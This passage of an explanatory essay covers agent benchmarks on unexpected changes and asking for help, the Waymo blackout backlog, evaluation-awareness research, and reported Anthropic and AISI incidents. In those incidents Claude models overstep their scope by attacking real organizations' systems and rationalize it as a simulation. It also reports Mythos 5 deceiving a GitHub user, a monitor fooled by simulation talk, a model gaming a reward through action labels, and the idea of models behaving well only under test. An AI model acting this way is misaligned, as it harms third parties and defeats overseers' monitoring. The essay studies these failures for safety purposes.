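| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

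Average success fell from 84.1% on ordinary tasks to 53.4% on changed ones. On two other sets of tasks, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. More capable models generally handled the changes better, though not consistently. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on ordinary tasks but scored almost 13 points lower on changed ones. More reasoning between commands raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium reasoning effort.

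The researchers then described the change in the instructions without explaining how to deal with it. They measured how much of the lost performance this recovered:

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on ordinary tasks − success when not told)

For example, an agent that solves 80% of ordinary tasks, 50% of changed ones and 71% of changed ones when told about the change recovers 21 of the 30 percentage points it lost, or 70%. Recovery averaged 71.7% across the seven models and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. So the agents could usually complete the changed tasks, and most of the loss came from having to discover the change themselves. But an agent that is told about the change doesn't have to find the evidence, recognize it or diagnose the cause, so this result alone can't show which of those steps went wrong.

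### From recognizing a change to revising the plan

To measure recognition and revision separately, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge label every turn of the runs on changed tasks. In each run, the agent counted as recognizing the change if it explicitly treated the evidence as unexpected, and as revising its plan only if the new approach got past the obstacle.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
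|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

A test that measured only recognition would have rated these two models equal. The fifth premise nearly held for GPT-5.5 but often failed for Grok-4.20. Diagnosing the cause seems to have been especially important. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, compared with 20% when it revised without one.

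The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 built the tasks, which include only changes it could sometimes overcome. It also judged the runs, and it used a high level of reasoning while Grok-4.20 used none. A revision counted only if it worked, so Grok-4.20's lower figure also reflects weaker technical skill.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, failed mostly at or before recognition. It didn't recognize the change in 19.4% of runs, and its revision rate was only about three percentage points below its recognition rate. Singh and colleagues stress that recognizing a change isn't enough, which is true of the weaker models. GPT-5.5's results make progress in recognition more valuable, although the silent change of encoding suggests that an agent may need to look for evidence before any score could flag the change.

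### Training agents on changed environments

Agents can learn to handle such changes. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 tasks. In some versions of the training, half of the tasks had a changed environment.

| Training | Ordinary tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
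| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the model labeling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model much more competent but widened the gap between ordinary and changed tasks from 29 to 46 points. Training on changed tasks more than doubled success on new changed tasks, with almost no loss elsewhere. This method resembles outlier exposure for image detectors and has a similar limit. Because AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, the gain may be smaller for kinds of change that AGNI would never generate. On a separate, harder set of tasks, success on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

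Rewarding the model for appearing to respond to surprises backfired in one experiment. The model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure, but only if it had labeled one of its actions "diagnose" or "revise". After training, it used one of those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But more of its commands failed, and its success rate on changed tasks dropped from 37.9% to 25.1%.

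AGNI also doesn't test whether an agent will stop or ask for help. Every task has a solution, no person is available to help, and an agent scores only by finishing. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that installs software packages. A setting added for the test prevented the program from finding any packages, and the successful agent deleted it. That was right in the test, but on a company's computer an administrator might have added the same setting to keep out unapproved software. The agent at PocketOS also persisted when it met an obstacle, by finding another access token. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by breaking operational rules, and they suggest that future tests check whether agents respect access limits.

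### Useful surprises that agents ignored

A blocked command forces an agent to react, because it can't continue as planned. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) looked at surprises that an agent could safely ignore. They placed the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, either as a file called solution.sh or as a documented command. They measured how often the agent came across the solution and how often it did anything with it, such as reading the file. The table gives the range across three models.

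| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (tasks in a terminal) | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
| AppWorld (email, notes and calendars) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

On AppWorld, the help text stated that the command "returns the complete solution to this task". GPT-OSS-120B received that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5% of them. Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

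The agents probably missed information that would have helped them. In some runs, an agent may have left the solution alone because using it would be cheating, but even reading the file counted as acting on it. The instruction that most increased acting on the file required agents to investigate every file they discovered. It also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, where there was nothing to cheat with.

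In Terminal-Bench runs where GPT-OSS-120B came across the solution, it opened or used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every effort level. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool improved their ordinary performance but made them less likely to look at a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool apply it directly instead of first examining their surroundings.

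Narrow training had a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first try than one trained on varied terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten tries per task, the model with varied training solved more (69.0% against 65.8%). Training an agent heavily on the work it will do may therefore make it less responsive to anything out of the ordinary, even as its test scores rise.

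The three models in this study were weaker than the best available, and the study planted a helpful solution rather than a danger. The results are still relevant to warnings that don't block an agent's progress. For example, an agent could still use a token that controls live data even if a note in the company's documentation warned about it.

### Quitting and asking

AI agents often fail to ask for help even when a person is available. In *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI removed a few critical details from complex tasks. Agents solved up to 89% of the tasks with complete information but as few as 4% when the details were missing. They usually filled the gaps with confident assumptions. A follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues, *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), reports that agents with a tool for asking a human solved only about 30% of tasks with missing details, even when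 one success in three attempts was enough, compared with 80% to 90% with full information.

Instructions can make agents stop more often. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 models and 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as email. One version of the prompt told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The instruction raised average safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling the agent only that it could quit raised safety by 0.17.

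So the models could identify some risky situations but didn't stop unless the prompt made stopping part of the task. This only indirectly supports the weak claim that the image gains are some evidence about agents, because a familiar action can be risky and an unfamiliar one harmless. Plaut also notes that the experiment had no comparison prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting. Any reminder to be careful might have had much the same effect.

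Whether an agent should ask for help also depends on whether the help would make a difference. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that estimates how well it will manage alone and how useful a person's intervention would be. In simulation, it did better than robots that asked whenever a score crossed a threshold. In a study with people and a real robot, this approach improved exploration and reduced the supervisor's work.

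### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that asking for help can make learning safe when some mistakes are permanent. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, so no method that learns only by trying actions can guarantee a good result.

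In their model, the agent may ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor demonstrates the action it would take. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. The algorithm guarantees that regret and the expected number of requests both grow more slowly than T. Their averages per step therefore shrink toward zero, so the agent eventually performs about as well as the mentor and rarely asks for help. It does this by following an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones.

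The guarantee assumes local generalization, meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. The algorithm also requires perfect measurements of the distance between situations, which Plaut calls "unrealistic". He gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray. They normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. The theorem is a reason to want agents that recognize unfamiliar situations, but it assumes this ability, so it isn't evidence that agents have it.

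The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on regret grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound on regret per step falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps when n is 1, and after 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. Real agents may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

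Some further assumption is necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall to zero only if the mentor's behavior follows a rule that a learner could pick up if there were no risk of catastrophe.

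Plaut also describes a later result, by Liaw and Plaut (2026), for an agent with no mentor. The agent can abstain at any time by switching to a safe fallback, and it explores outward from familiar situations so that no single error does too much harm. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently of one another, but an agent's actions can make later situations depend on earlier ones. It also assumes that abstaining never does harm.

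### When a whole fleet asks at once

When a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and turned off many of its traffic lights, Waymo's driverless taxis could not count on a mentor being available or on stopping being safe. The taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked a remote team to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that requests piled up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote staff give advice and do not take control of the car.

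Such a system can break down quickly when many cars need help at once. In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes two minutes. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, and four operators can answer 120. If an outage makes every moving car ask once every 15 minutes, the operators can keep only about 30 cars moving while the other 970 wait. Staffing for the average rate works if the cars meet unusual situations at different times, but an outage affects them all together. Plaut and colleagues' theorem limits how often one agent asks over a long period, but it doesn't prevent many agents from asking at the same time.

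Other sources support Waymo's explanation. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars coped well early in the blackout and that requests increasingly overloaded the remote team in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

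Waymo's first account of the consequences was less complete. The company said that pausing the service had kept its cars from adding to congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. But Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. The following month, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing, San Francisco cited three events that directly affected the fire department and warned that the city's records were incomplete. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny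 in San Francisco over past failures*.

The cars recognized the situation. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals and deliberately had the cars ask for confirmation, a precaution that had worked in smaller outages. A novelty detector with a perfect score would have made no difference, or would have generated even more requests.

Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact anyone. This is much like AGNI's experiment with describing the change in the instructions, and it should prevent another such backlog. It works only for changes that someone at the company has identified. It also removes a check, because a notified car will go ahead even at an intersection where a remote worker might have advised it to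 wait.

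## Whether models can tell a real deployment from a test

Apart from the PocketOS deletion and the San Francisco blackout, nearly all the evidence about agents so far comes from tests. Using it to predict what agents will do at work relies on the last of the six premises, that an ability shown in tests carries over to real situations. That premise can fail if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

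Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Measuring this ability is the most direct existing way to check whether a system detects that deployment differs from testing. A model usually has no record of its final tests, but it can assess whether a situation looks like something a tester would build.

Telling a real deployment from a test differs from out-of-distribution detection, which compares an input with familiar data. A school math problem is familiar, yet a model can infer that it probably comes from a benchmark, because nobody seems to need the answer. A bug report about software released last week is unfamiliar, but it very likely comes from someone whose program is broken. To get both cases right, the model has to reason about who produced the input and why.

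### Asking models to recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability much as image researchers measure OOD detection. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as chatbot conversations and coding sessions that developers had shared. A model reads a transcript and chooses between two answers to a question about it. Some questions are directly about whether the interaction was an evaluation. Others are about who benefits from it, whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like, or whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone.

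For each model, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of up to five questions from a list of 20. If v_k is 1 when the model's answer to question k points to an evaluation and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K

Across 12 models, the AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model in each company's family did best, with scores rising from 76% to 89% for Anthropic, 78% to 83% for OpenAI and 76% to 87% for Google. Four open models scored between 78% and 81%. Anthropic's lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so size probably explains part of Anthropic's rise. Still, the trend fits the idea that recognizing situations improves with general ability.

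Questions about a transcript's purpose and its origin sometimes got different answers. On two benchmarks made of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the purpose was to measure a model's performance, but when the researchers asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually identified them as tests. It could apparently recognize both that a transcript came from a benchmark and that the task in it was practical.

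This benchmark shares a weakness with the older image benchmarks, where detectors could score well by picking up quirks of the image collections. In a comparison of six models, differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues developed a partial correction for this, but the scores above don't include it.

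A transcript's format is also a clue to whether it is a test, since about 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A model that classified every chat as a test and every agent session as real would have an AUROC of about 60% without considering the purpose of the interaction.

The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests without being asked, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly. A model could hide the ability by giving wrong answers, and nobody has yet tested whether any do.

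### When the tasks are the same

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a more controlled comparison. The team used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarized the real tasks and had models do them again in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and produced the results of each command. Only the environment differed between the real and simulated tasks.

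When the researchers showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation, most did worse than guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models did much better when the simulated transcripts came from scenarios that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company. Their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes.

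Souly and colleagues call the first kind of recognition environment-driven and the second task-driven. The difference matters in an emergency, because a real crisis will look like a test to an agent that has learned that high stakes usually mean a test. Souly and colleagues defend their tests by arguing that the same tasks would probably raise the same suspicion in deployment. That helps keep the tests representative, but it also means that a model could mistake deployment for a test when its actions have serious consequences.

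### What models notice without being asked

No researcher asks a deployed model whether its situation is real. In the AISI scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

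Silence doesn't mean that a model has failed to register the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the resulting activations gave a direction v, and the score of a new prompt x was the projection of its activations a(x) onto that direction:

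s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

In each model's best layer, this score separated real conversations from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 70%. Other layers were less informative, and some layers of the Olmo models did worse than guessing. In the Olmo models, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the distinction was already present after pretraining, and the first stage of post-training strengthened it. This resembles Ferrando and colleagues' finding about familiar and unfamiliar names and adds some support for the idea that broad pretraining produces useful internal signals.

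The models rarely stated the distinction in their responses. Another model graded those responses for signs of evaluation awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. The internal score also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. For most of the models, a random direction correlated at least as strongly with those mentions. But the signal can influence what a model writes. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the "evaluator" side, the models they tried this on mentioned testing more.

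### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models had to tell real systems from test ones during capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic had given them. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In seven runs, models gained access to the systems of real organizations unrelated to the exercise.

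Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered six of those runs. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. The table combines the two accounts.

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | What the model concluded | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live website with records of real users | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the model lost access |
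| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates, bot protection on a public software registry, outside machines installing its software | An elaborate simulation of the internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Genuine certificates and, much later, a real company's name | First a sealed replica of the internet, then a real company outside the exercise | The model stopped its attack |
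| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that seemed unrelated to the exercise | Part of the exercise | The session used up its token budget |

The early version of Opus 4.6 also tried eight times to give up on the exercise after it accidentally made its target unreachable. The command for giving up didn't work because of another configuration mistake.

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on. After meeting the registry's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing its malicious software there would then be a real attack and unacceptable. At its next step, it abandoned this view because it didn't recognize the organizations behind the certificates, which were genuine, and took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged them.

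A novelty detector might well have flagged those details, but detecting that something is new doesn't establish what it means. The world had presumably changed since the model's training data ended, and the model took the unfamiliar details for fakes. Models without search made a similar mistake in *DeclineCraft*, where they often denied the premises of questions about recent events.

### What happened when researchers edited the evidence

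Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models had read. This shows whether the models would have behaved differently with better evidence that the situation was real.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It said that they might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
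| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Research model | None, starting where it had originally stopped | It stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It never stopped |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It always stopped |
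| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the real website in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In the most encouraging part of its July account, Anthropic wrote that its most recent model at the time stopped when it realized its environment was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The 5.5% from the reruns suggests that the model was lucky to stop when it did. It might still have stopped later, because a small chance of stopping at each step can add up over a long run. But if whatever kept it going at one step also kept it going at the next, it could have continued indefinitely.

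A reminder of the rules also wore off quickly. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The model was able to follow the instruction, but its own recent activity seems to have outweighed it.

### Failure to recognize, or disregard

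In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew that interpretation, and it now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning that favored whatever justified continuing. It also regrets making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written.

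Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. When the researchers paused its run and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system, but when they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real, so a better detector of real environments would have given it no new information. It was wrong about authorization mainly because it hardly ever considered whether it had permission.

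Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognize the evidence, but something in the context suppressed that ability.

Some of that gap may have been reasonable, because the separate copies didn't have a prompt telling them there was no internet access. Suppose, to use invented numbers, the prompt left the model only 1% sure it could reach real systems, and each sign of reality was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign would raise that to about 3%, so the model would still have good reason to believe the prompt. Five independent signs would raise it to 71%, and ten to 99.8%. Mythos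 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never made a systematic check.

The signs aren't independent, though, if the model suspects it is in a complete replica of the internet, because a perfect replica would produce all of them. This makes the replica theory very hard to refute from inside. But the theory requires someone to have built a copy of the internet for a single exercise, which should have counted against it.

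Other results suggest that the model disregarded evidence that its actions might have real effects. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, although the evidence hadn't become weaker. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question included a promise that the operators wouldn't read the answer, compared with 13% without that promise. Tools for interpreting its activations sometimes indicated "this is real" while the model was writing about a simulation, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic gives them little weight. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

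The internal research model fits the first reading better. It spent about 50,000 tokens trying to determine whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer. Its judgment was also biased, since it read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy read 66% as real. But it admitted this when asked. When Anthropic gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

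Even on the charitable reading, the main problem was that Mythos 5, like the weaker agents in the AGNI experiment, noticed the evidence that the target might be real but did not change its plan. When researchers asked at one point how likely it was that the target was real, it said 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise for no reason, a model should stop whenever the probability that the target is real is above 0.1%. By that standard, Mythos 5 should have stopped, or at least checked, at every estimate it gave except the vague "or less".

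### The effect of the false instructions

The prompts gave the models a bad premise. If a model accepts that it has no internet access, then anything that looks like the internet must be fake, and more realistic evidence only makes the fake seem more elaborate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this setup contributed to the behavior. The company now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

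Training may have had the same effect as the prompts. Many of the environments in which Claude learns are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In a small fraction of training episodes, Mythos 5 took reckless or dishonest actions and excused them by saying, correctly each time, that the website or program was fake. A model trained mostly in simulations would find real deployments less familiar.

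The false prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved similarly without it. In a separate test in July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions against outside parties, and nobody had told them to avoid the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the model still seems to have concluded that the developers it dealt with there were part of the scenario.

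AISI said it couldn't yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) that Anthropic judged the behavior severe.

### An ability that works in both directions

These models behaved worse when they took their situation to be a simulation, or at least described it as one. Better recognition of real situations should make such models safer. But a misaligned system, whose aims differ from its developers', could use the same ability to behave well only when it recognizes a test.

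Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it classifies its situation as deployment. If it classifies 70% of tests and 70% of deployments correctly, it will misbehave in 30% of tests and 70% of deployments. If its accuracy rises to 95%, it will misbehave in only 5% of tests but 95% of deployments, so the test results improve as the actual behavior gets worse. A higher score on EvalDetectBench is therefore good or bad depending on how the model uses its ability to tell tests from deployment, which the score doesn't measure.

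This limits what clean test results can establish. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their scenarios, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rates are encouraging, but the test can't show whether they would have mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

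A system can also mislead the people or programs monitoring it without planning to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor concluded that no harm was possible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in its four incidents. In the AISI test, however, Mythos 5 deceived outsiders. When a GitHub user flagged its contribution as malicious, it denied wrongdoing, replaced the harmful code with a new version, and publicly claimed to have fixed an accident.

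Plaut treats the move from supervised to unsupervised conditions as a distribution shift and argues that this shift triggers deceptive behavior. If so, a misaligned agent with an excellent shift detector would be more dangerous than one without. This is an objection to his proposal that agents should recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help, since a misaligned agent would have no incentive to cooperate.

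Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He replies that asking for help belongs in the training that makes an agent aligned and isn't meant to catch misaligned systems after release. An agent trained to be unsure of its true objective would have a reason to ask, because it would learn more about that objective from the answer.

The reply is reasonable, but developers would still need another way to find out whether the training worked. Anthropic's experience modestly supports starting there. The company built training tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

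Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly from concern that they made the model lazy. It had also penalized the model for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. It measured the improvement in simulated scenarios, so it is still unknown how much would carry over to the real internet.
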